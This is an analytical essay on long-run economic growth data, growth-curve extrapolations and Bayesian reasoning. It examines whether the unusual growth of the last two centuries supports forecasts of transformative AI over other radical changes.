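# Why an unusual era of economic growth does not by itself point to AI

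## The unusual growth record and the argument drawn from it

Over the last two or three centuries the world economy has grown many times faster than in any earlier period. Economists have long tried to explain this growth, and more recently some writers have cited it in reply to people who find it unbelievable that artificial intelligence could remake the world within this century. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2021 was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the argument at length on his blog Cold Takes, in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He uses figures about output and a calculation about atoms to support a claim about how much evidence a forecast of powerful AI needs.

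### The record

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, after removing the effect of inflation. Because growth compounds, a growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, a rate that ABC News, in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), called sluggish. By the standards of the last ten thousand years it is extremely fast. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gives the dates at which growth first passed three thresholds in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021):

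| Annual growth of GWP | When the world first passed it | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | about 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% | soon after 1900 | about 23 years |
| 30% | never | under 3 years |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years, and the next took about 500. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth above 30% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set the threshold at ten times current rates, which is roughly the same.

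These dates are based on a data series in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The series begins in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people each lived on $400 a year, for a total output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. World output reaches $741 billion in 1820 and about $74 trillion in 2019. It therefore grew about 460-fold in the nearly twelve thousand years before 1820, at an average of about 0.05% a year, and then 100-fold in the next two centuries, at about 2.3% a year.

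The early figures are guesses. Roodman explains that most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of population. Toby Newberry reviewed the population data in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) and judged their quality "surprisingly poor". Many datasets draw on one another, and several rely on a 1978 atlas that bases its population estimates for before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorillas. Even the compilers of the dataset Newberry trusts most put their uncertainty at 10% for 1800, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE.

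Bad data make it hard to tell whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, the question Ben Garfinkel took up in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). They matter much less for the claim that recent growth is unusual, because simple arithmetic supports most of that claim. If the world economy had grown at 2% a year for the thousand years before 2019, its annual output at the start would have been only about $185,000, enough to support fewer than 500 people at subsistence. The economist Michael Kremer's estimate of the world population in the year 1000, reproduced in DeLong (1998), is 265 million. Even if that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, growth at anything like today's rate must be recent.

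Within the unusual era, though, growth in the richest countries has been remarkably steady. Economists call these countries the frontier and usually use the United States to represent them. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, multiplying about twentyfold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) plots American income per person since 1870 against a steady 2% line. The two lines stay close except during the Great Depression and the wartime rebound. World output grows somewhat faster than 2% because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up.

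The same history can therefore look quite different depending on where a chart starts. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* charts it twice, on a scale where steady growth makes a straight line. The chart that starts in 1950 is close to straight, so it is natural to extend the line at the same slope. The chart that starts in 5000 BCE bends upwards and ends almost vertical.

### Why 2% a year cannot last

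Karnofsky examines how long growth of 2% a year could go on by projecting it 8,200 years ahead. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years, or about 234 times over the period, which multiplies it by about 3×10^70. He compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy. For the galaxy's mass he takes the highest estimate that Wikipedia lists, 4.5 trillion suns, and he assumes that all of it is hydrogen, which raises the count because hydrogen is the lightest atom. He gets 5.4×10^69 atoms. Nobody could bring in more from outside the galaxy in time, because it extends much further than the 8,200 light-years that light could travel. The economy would then have to fit five or six of today's world economies into each atom.

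Karnofsky adapted the idea from the economist Robin Hanson. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a passage in which Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every fifteen years for ten thousand years. It would then grow by a factor of 10^200, compared with about 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky more cautiously assumes 2% growth, roughly the rate of the most advanced economies, because faster world growth includes poor countries catching up, which can't continue indefinitely.

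The exact number of atoms hardly matters. If the galaxy held a million times as many, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach the limit of one of today's world economies per atom only 700 years later. The growth rate matters far more. At 3% a year the economy would reach that limit in about 5,400 years, and at 1% in about 16,000.

Many economists will object at once that an economy produces value, and that value has no fixed price in atoms. Bryan Caplan made this point against Hanson on Econlib (2009): "Economics is about value, not matter." People might go on enjoying ever better simulated worlds without using more material. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by granting the objection a great deal. Suppose that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Suppose next a whole year of such seconds,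 and one person enjoying that year for every atom in the galaxy. By his figures, growth of 2% would pass even this total in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year. The slip is harmless, since correcting it brings the date forward by little more than a century.)

He concedes that such growth is possible in theory and does not call this a proof. He objects that nobody has a positive reason to expect a trend of two hundred years to last for another ten thousand. *This Can Go On, Pt 2*, a reply to him, warns against trusting intuition about such quantities. An ancient Egyptian would have thought it absurd that people might one day each produce 150 times as much, yet they do. The warning is fair, but 150 is vastly smaller than 10^70. The first part of the reply, *This Can Go On, Pt 1*, also accepts that 2% growth for 8,200 years looks unfeasible.

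So the current growth rate is probably temporary, but the calculation gives only a latest date for it to change. The change could come in any of the next eighty-two centuries, and the argument about atoms gives no reason to expect it in this one.

### Three ways for it to end

Karnofsky describes three futures in which growth of a few percent a year stops. One is stagnation, in which new discoveries and resources run short and the economy settles near its maximum size. Another is explosion, in which growth speeds up before it meets the limits. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20. The third is collapse, in which a catastrophe ends civilisation or sets it back so far that it never regains today's rate of growth. Any of the three would be a radical change from the growth that everyone alive is used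 to. He adds that something else might happen instead.

He does not think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because the long record shows growth speeding up, and the curve that Roodman fitted to it reaches infinity this century. Stagnation would not require AI. In his account, AI is one of the technologies that might set off an explosion in growth, alongside "digital people" (conscious minds running as software). It is also one of the dangers that might cause a collapse, along with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

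*This Can Go On, Pt 1* proposes a fourth future, the "simmer scenario". Growth slips to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year, roughly the rate of the world economy around 1400, and stays there for 25,000 years, until people can reach the resources of other galaxies. The reply argues only that this scenario should be considered, not that it is the most likely. The scenario weakens any quick inference from "this can't go on" to "something dramatic is coming", because growth could fade to such a rate over many generations without an upheaval in any single century.

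### The burden of proof

Karnofsky uses the growth record in an argument about transformative AI, which he defines as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he compares the scale of this change to that of the Industrial Revolution, the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans. Open Philanthropy had used a similar definition since 2016, but Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" that business people talk about.

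Economic work on transformative AI needs a numerical definition. Davidson uses one from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Because fast growth is part of this definition, if economists could show that growth will stay near 3% until 2100, they would also show that transformative AI in this sense is not coming this century, whatever computers could do by then.

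In 2021, Karnofsky defended a forecast that gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, he argues for taking such numbers seriously, and part of his argument concerns growth.

1. Critics find transformative AI this century too strange to believe, and conclude that anyone who predicts it owes them exceptionally good arguments. Karnofsky thinks this a reasonable first reaction and admits that it was his own.
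2. Behind the reaction he looks for a simple view of the world that makes the prediction improbable from the start. One candidate is economic. World output has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, AI that automated research might push that to 100% or more, and the world does not change so fast. This view yields a low prior, meaning the probability that someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence.
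3. The longer record undermines that view. Growth of a few percent a year is itself a recent and extreme departure from what came before, and it cannot continue for more than another eighty centuries or so.
4. The era is already strange, then, and its steadiness is a poor reason for a very low prior. The burden of proof falls. Careful estimates of when transformative AI will arrive can deserve belief "even if they involve a lot of guesswork".

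The estimates of when AI will arrive come from other evidence, such as surveys of AI researchers and comparisons between the computing power that AI developers can afford and that of the brain. Karnofsky's summary of the series also presents as separate claims that AI of the relevant kind will probably arrive this century and that "we live in a wild time." He offers the second claim to readers who find the rest too wild to take seriously.

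He also admits that the steady growth of recent times still makes him doubtful about very early dates, 2036 or before. *A note on historical economic growth* explains why he thinks the argument would survive in a somewhat weaker form if better data showed that history consists of separate periods, each with its own growth rate, rather than one long acceleration. That seems right, because sudden jumps in the growth rate are as much evidence as a smooth acceleration against the claim that growth does not speed up dramatically. He also has other grounds for calling the century special, including how early it may fall in a very long human future and how recently people began trying to build AI.

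If the four steps succeed, a forecast of transformative AI no longer fails merely because it would break the pattern of steady growth. The same is true of a forecast of any other upheaval on that scale. Karnofsky allows for this. Before looking at AI research in any detail, he calls transformative AI "or something equally momentous" somewhat likely this century. He notes in *This Can't Go On* that his case for a remarkable century rests on "pretty basic observations, not detailed reasoning about AI". A revolution in biotechnology, a new source of energy or a way of building things atom by atom could be equally momentous. A lasting halt to growth, or a catastrophe, would also end the unusual era. The broad claim needs further support before it points to AI in particular.

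## Growth curves give dates and speeds but name no cause

Since 1960, several researchers have fitted equations to the record of economic growth and extrapolated them. One projection has the world economy becoming infinite around 2047, and another has it doubling every two weeks. Neither calculation contains any information about inventions, although the results sound like forecasts of a tremendous one.

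### What goes in and what comes out

A long-run extrapolation starts with a list of dates and an estimate, for each date, of how many people were alive or how much they produced. The lists are short and unevenly spaced. In the series Roodman relies on, the first two entries are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. The researcher picks an equation, finds the constants that fit the list best, and calculates the same quantities, and therefore their growth rates, for future dates.

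AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots DeLong's output estimates in a way that brings out the main pattern. The chart sets the economy's doubling time against its size, with the dates only as labels, and growth rates rise roughly in step with size. The standard equation for this is

growth rate = s·y^B

where y is the size of the economy or population, s sets the general pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential, at the same rate for ever. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

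Any B above 0 sends y to infinity by a definite date. The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so the equation amounts to dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Its solution is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

where y₀ is the size at the start and t is the number of years since. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must eventually reach zero, and y^(−B) approaches zero only as y grows without limit. This takes 1/(B·g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start.

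Doubling times show the same thing. If B is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes about 14, the one after that about 9, and infinitely many doublings take only about 63 years in total. If B is 0.01, the doublings shorten much more slowly and the total is about 2,900 years, which is still finite.

### Infinity on a Friday

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) first showed how well this equation matches long-run population. The paper begins with fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose growth the equation does not match. The flies compete for space and food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might master its surroundings better and grow faster.

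To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. B came out very close to 1, and the typical gap between curve and estimate was about 7%. On the fitted curve, population reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke.

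Von Foerster and his coauthors didn't expect infinitely many people either, as Time magazine reported in 1960. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show that projecting a fixed model forward is hopeless and to persuade people to act on population growth.

The date has now passed. The formula divides 179 billion by roughly the number of years left, which gives more than 200 billion people at the start of 2026. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Even if the end date slipped by the full margin of error, five and a half years, the formula would give some 30 billion people by now.

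The forecast did well for a surprisingly long time, though. A chart in Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, shows it tracking real population until the 1990s, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then, the accelerating growth that the equation describes had already ended. As Roodman points out in his essay for Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to about 2.7% by 1990. Because population had been running somewhat ahead of the curve, the totals continued to match the forecast for a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall.

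People had begun having fewer children. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as incomes rise, had begun in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century and was now spreading worldwide. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that stabilizing the population would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and they thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate roughly halved without any such worldwide mechanism.

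This failure is a strong reason not to trust a curve just because it fits. The curve closely matched two thousand years of data and predicted the next three decades well, yet it still failed when people's behavior changed. The failure is weaker evidence about output, because population was a good stand-in for output only while nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Roodman notes that growth in total output has slowed less than population growth. The failure also does not show that the earlier acceleration was unreal.

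### Output reaches infinity in 2047

Roodman applied the same kind of equation to his GWP series. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), his technical paper, adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky discovery can shift everything that follows. He hoped randomness would make infinite GWP possible rather than certain. In his twenty simulated histories, GWP became infinite by 3000 BCE in one and had not done so by 5000 CE in some others.

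His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With the 2019 economy as the starting point, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That last figure depends on the equation continuing to hold, an assumption that failed for population.

The model's fit already shows problems. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's projections. Output in 1870 and 1913, each tested against a projection from earlier data, was also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, growth has instead been slower and steadier than the model projects. By the formula for the time remaining, ignoring random shocks, an economy with B at 0.55 and 28 years to go before output becomes infinite should have been growing about 6.5% a year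 in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, a rate of 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the simple equation reaches infinity in the late 2060s.

Roodman doesn't take the prediction of infinite output literally. He points out that the time new ideas take to spread would alone keep output finite, although it could still become enormous. He treats the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look.

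### A few jumps instead of one curve

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead fitted a series of growth modes to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at roughly constant intervals. The formula Hanson used allows the change from one mode to the next to be either sharp or gradual.

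| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. He explained the gap by saying that the world was still partway through a slow transition from farming to industry. If so, growth should have kept speeding up, but the next doubling took about 19 years.

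Each mode in the table is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson estimated that if the next jump were like an earlier one, the new doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which jump he used. He had only three jumps to use, and one of them was from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the growth of the human population. The agreement between the three estimates also depends on the formula. A simpler formula, which adds the modes together, needs four modes to fit the data and gives a next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years.

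Hanson's dates are even less reliable. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. He also refit the curve using only data up to 1900. The doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date of the transition shifted by forty years, and he concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates.

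### Garfinkel's doubts

Both approaches need early data good enough to show a pattern. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. He found almost nothing to support it. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-grounded archaeological data, mostly from radiocarbon dating, are if anything slightly at odds with the claim. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long trend does. Forecasters can't extrapolate from a one-off change, so he sees less reason to expect another growth explosion.

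In a comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano stopped relying on the figures for the years 1 to 1500, because a 50% error in the population estimate for year 1 would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration because it matches the period since 1500, where the data are better, and because a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust and should fit well whether or not it is true.

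Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any B above 0 leads to an explosion. He also complained that people in this debate rarely say how they expect random errors to behave, and without that nobody can say which curve fits better. He is right about the mathematics, but that does not make the early data more reliable. When Garfinkel ran a regression on the population series up to 1700, the exponent fell between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero. Roodman conceded much of the case for jumps over smooth acceleration. He wrote that growth may well speed up in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he did not accept that a history of episodes makes a future explosion less likely, since Hanson's version also leads to one.

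Karnofsky takes a similar view in his note on Cold Takes, so his case would survive in a weaker form under the growth-mode reading. He thinks the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. He is cautious about Hanson's numbers because there is no strong reason for growth modes to arrive on any schedule, and he calls the extrapolation a best guess at what would happen if they did. Some of Hanson's figures would put the explosion in the next century.

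I would give Garfinkel the better of the argument about the data.

The early figures are too poor to establish a smooth trend, and without one there is little support for the date of 2047. His criticism does not cast doubt on the modern acceleration, so another acceleration remains possible.

The two readings imply different forecasts. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), AI Impacts takes no side but notes that the growth-modes reading implies slower growth while the present mode lasts, and then perhaps a sudden jump to a much faster rate.

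### Where the causes come from

If world output had followed the same path with a different set of inventions behind it, every number in these calculations would be the same. Von Foerster and his colleagues came close to making this point about their own equation, which did not distinguish one technological revolution from another. They observed that population had stayed near their curve for two thousand years, through several such revolutions, and took this as grounds for confidence that suitable technology would keep turning up.

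Hanson took the names of his growth modes from history books, not from the growth data. His simpler four-mode version produced a mode that began around 1730, in which the economy doubled every 58 years. He could find no natural interpretation for it and labelled it "??" in his table. For the next mode, he again had to look outside the series, to other people's predictions about nanotechnology and computers replacing human labour. If the Industrial Revolution was a sharp break, then particular technologies can change the growth of the whole world economy and it matters a great deal which one comes next, but the dates and totals still don't help identify it.

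The economic models behind Roodman's curve include technology, but only as a single quantity. In his worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy can then triple every input, and output rises ninefold, to 36. This is a version of the ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. It could explain why growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, but a unit of technology in the example could be a better plough or a better computer chip.

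The forecast speeds do rule some things out. An economy that doubled every two weeks could not depend on human families for its workers, because they cannot double in number that fast. But that inference uses knowledge about human reproduction, and it depends on the two-week figure, whereas another of Hanson's own fits gives four years.

Even the direction of the change depends on what the modeller includes. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy still grew slowly for a long time and then took off, as the real one did, but the take-off exhausted the resources and output crashed. He nevertheless names AI as "the most plausible channel" for another explosion, because computers already carry out basic operations a million times faster than the brain and researchers are getting better at making them work like brains. Neither reason depends on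 his growth curve.

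## How far an unusual era shifts the odds between possible changes

A growth record can affect what we should expect from this century even if it contains no information about inventions. If the unusual era makes some radical change more likely, it probably makes AI more likely too, since AI is one possible cause of such a change. But the probability of biotechnology, nanotechnology, new energy sources and catastrophes might rise just as much. We can calculate how much each probability changes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

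### Revising odds

The rule is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example based on American death statistics. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. Suppose we learn that this person was at least 75 years old. 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. The odds of death rise to about 1 to 11, or a probability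 of 8.2%. The person's age is strong evidence of death, but the person probably survived because so few people die in any one year.

In *Confirmation and Relevance*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon warns that the word "confirmed" is ambiguous. A scientist who calls a theory confirmed may mean that it is now close to certain, or only that a new result has made it more likely than before. Results that only make a theory more likely could keep accumulating forever without raising its probability above a quarter.

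More generally, evidence changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two claims only to the extent that one predicts the evidence better than the other. If AI was twice as likely as biotechnology beforehand, and both predict the unusual era equally well, AI is still twice as likely afterwards.

### An example with invented numbers

All the percentages in this example are made up. Suppose that someone who has not yet thought about economic history puts a 90% probability on no radical change this century. The remaining 10% is for five possible changes: 4% for AI, 2% for biotechnology, 1% for nanotechnology, 1% for a new source of energy and 2% for collapse. Each figure is the probability that this will be the century's main change, so only one can be right. (Leaving out a lasting halt to growth keeps the table short.)

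Now this person learns about the unusual era. Suppose such an era is five times as probable if the century brings any one of the five radical changes as it is if the century brings none. Multiplying the probability of each radical change by five and leaving "none" alone gives 90, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 10. Dividing each number by their total, 140, turns them back into probabilities. The last two columns use the same method with different assumptions.

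| This century's main change | Before the evidence | Era 5 times as probable under every radical change | 10 times under AI, 5 times under the others | 5 times under the others, no more probable under energy than under none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 64.3% | 56.3% | 66.2% |
| AI | 4% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Biotechnology | 2% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 1% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
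| New energy source | 1% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Collapse | 2% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| All radical changes | 10% | 35.7% | 43.8% | 33.8% |
| AI's share of that total | 40% | 40% | 57% | 43% |

If the same factor of five applies to every radical change, the probability of AI rises from 4% to 14.3%. Every other radical change also becomes about three and a half times as likely, so AI's share of the total stays at the 40% this person assumed at the start.

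Stronger evidence of the same kind would not favor AI over other radical changes. If the era were fifty times as probable under every radical change as without one, the chance of some radical change would rise to 85% and the chance of AI to 34%. However large the factor, the chance of AI could never exceed 40%, because a factor that applies equally to every radical change leaves AI's share of their total probability at 40%.

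An unusual era makes AI more probable relative to its rivals only if such an era is more probable before AI than before them. With a factor of ten for AI and five for the rest, AI's share rises to 57%. If an unusual era is no more probable before an energy revolution than before an uneventful century, the probability of an energy revolution drops from 1% to 0.7%, even though the probability of radical change as a whole more than triples. It drops because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, and those of other changes have risen.

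Evidence that one of several rival changes is coming need not be evidence for each of them. It must raise the probability of at least one, because the probability that one of them is coming is the sum of their separate probabilities. It can also raise the probability of several at once, as in Salmon's example of a measurement that fits several different curves.

Evidence can also support a particular claim without supporting a more general claim that follows from it. Salmon credits this result to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and thinks most people find it hard to believe. If we start from the original percentages, and a discovery is twice as probable under AI as under no change and impossible under the other four radical changes, the probability of AI rises to 8.2%. An uneventful century also becomes more likely, because AI is now the only radical change left, so the total for radical change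 falls from 10% to 8.2%.

### Does the era favour any one change?

The factor of five needs justification. Taken literally, it means that centuries with a radical change are five times as likely as other centuries to come at the end of an unusually fast era. Nobody can check this by counting, because history contains only one such era. The best-known precedents, farming and industry, offer little support, because both began in economies that grew very slowly by today's standards, although growth had picked up somewhat in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

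The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, offers a better reason. If the long-run future depends on how people handle certain inventions, then a period of rapid invention is more likely to produce one of them. This is a good argument for a factor above one, but not for any particular number. It applies equally well to both of his examples, AI and exceptionally dangerous weapons.

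Justifying unequal factors would require a connection between two centuries of fast growth and one change in particular. One obvious connection is that powerful computers need electricity, precise mass production and a great many trained people, all of which the unusual era provided. If the world economy had spent the previous three centuries growing at the rate of 1400, AI in the 2000s would be astonishing, but so would fusion power, engineered viruses or machines that build things atom by atom. An asteroid can hit an economy of any kind. This connection therefore favours advanced technology over natural disasters, but it doesn't favour AI over biotechnology.

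Growth theory might favour AI if whatever once made growth accelerate is something that AI could multiply and a new energy source could not. The performance of AI systems could also favour AI, and the evidence would not have to be overwhelming. Someone who put the probability of AI at 14.3% would need further evidence only six times as probable under AI as under the alternatives to reach 50%. But that would be new evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Anyone who used it to justify a higher factor for AI in the table and then applied it again would be counting it twice.

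The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. On present information, the growth record undermines the hypothesis of "no radical change" but very few others.

### The list affects the priors

If AI's share stays at 40% unless something favours it, then much depends on where the 40% came from. Listing the possibilities and treating them equally is unreliable, because AI's share then depends on how the list is divided, even when nothing about the world has changed. AI gets 20% if the list is the five radical changes in the table, but 50% if it is only "AI" and "something else". Splitting collapse into nuclear war, pandemic and climate disaster makes seven entries and cuts AI to 14%, while splitting AI into three kinds instead raises it to 43%. People tend to make finer distinctions in subjects they know well,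 so an AI researcher who used this method would probably give AI a high share and a biologist a low one.

The problem also came up in the comments on MacAskill's blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested using Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in any of *n* periods a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of occurring in the next one. Ord applied it to events that would settle the long-run future, such as "value lock-in", in which one set of values gains permanent control.

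MacAskill asked what happens when the same rule is applied to more specific events, such as a lock-in of Kantian values, fascist values, or either of two varieties of utilitarianism. None of these has ever happened, so each gets the same probability as lock-in in general, which is about 1% counting the hundred centuries since civilisation began. This is contradictory because the four specific lock-ins then have a combined probability of 4%, while lock-in of any kind, which includes all four, has a probability of 1%. Ord agreed that there was a problem. He proposed giving each event its own starting probability, lower for narrower events, and using the rule only to keep track of the time that had passed without the event.

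In the growth debate too, the forecaster should first estimate how likely AI is as a whole and then divide that probability among kinds of AI. Some cases will still be hard to classify. If AI designs a virus that destroys civilisation, the event could count as AI, biotechnology or collapse, so the forecaster has to choose a rule for such cases before adding up the probabilities.

These difficulties do not affect the relative odds of two possible changes. In the murder example from the tutorial *Bayes' rule odds form*, the evidence makes Reverend Green 40 times as likely as Colonel Mustard to be the killer, however the remaining probability is divided among the other suspects. Similarly, adding an "unknown technology" row to the table would reduce AI's share of the total but would not change its two-to-one lead over biotechnology.

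### Removing an objection

Suppose six murder suspects have the same alibi: they were all at a party. The police then find out that the party took place on a different night. All six are serious suspects again, but the police still have no idea which of them did it.

Karnofsky's reply to the sceptics resembles this. To use the invented numbers, suppose a sceptic would have given AI 4% but cut the figure to 0.1% because growth has been steady for as long as anyone can remember. On learning how recent the steady growth is, the sceptic no longer has a reason for the cut and returns to 4%. Getting to 14.3% would take the further claim that an unusual era is more probable when a radical change is on the way. A consistent sceptic would also have made the same cut for biotechnology and nanotechnology, and would now reverse it for them too.

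Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the "most important century", in one sense or another, at 15–30%, and acknowledges that he still has much to show. He offers a simple calculation that gives a far lower chance. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, a given century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

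He thinks these figures are too low, because people alive now would be extremely early in such a long history. He finds it reasonable to expect humanity to start a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of doing so within the next 10,000. Either assumption makes the chance for any one century about 1 in 1,000. He notes that this is still roughly a hundred times below his own estimate, "so there's still a burden of proof."

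Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, and raising it to 30% takes a ratio of about 430. Karnofsky cites the growth record as a further sign that the century is unusual, but doesn't put a number on it. A factor of five, as in the table, would raise 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. Other evidence would have to account for nearly all of the rise to 15% or 30%.

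### Is this the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill argues that people alive today are very unlikely to be at the hinge. He is asking whether people who care about the far future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors, so he defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone could do by directly spending a given amount of resources then.

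MacAskill starts from base rates. If people settle even a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people may be yet to come. Someone who reasons as if picked at random from all these people has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive".

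He adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that was extremely unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, someone who seems to be among the most influential people ever should suspect a mistake in the reasoning. Such a mistake could arise because people notice the events of their own time more easily, and because campaigners against extinction have a motive to believe that the danger is great.

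In a gentler version of the calculation, in his 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one out of a hundred other centuries would see equally convincing signs. The founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars might all have looked decisive at the time. These assumptions give a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

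Starting from Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000, the same ratio would give 9%, not far below his range. That figure is too high, because Karnofsky's prior already includes some of the facts that MacAskill counts as evidence, such as how early in history people today are living. Still, the calculation shows that they disagree mainly about the prior. Ord also thinks the prior is the main issue in MacAskill's argument. He prefers priors that measure time in human lives instead of centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, and gets a 2.5% or 5% chance that the pivotal event comes in the next century.

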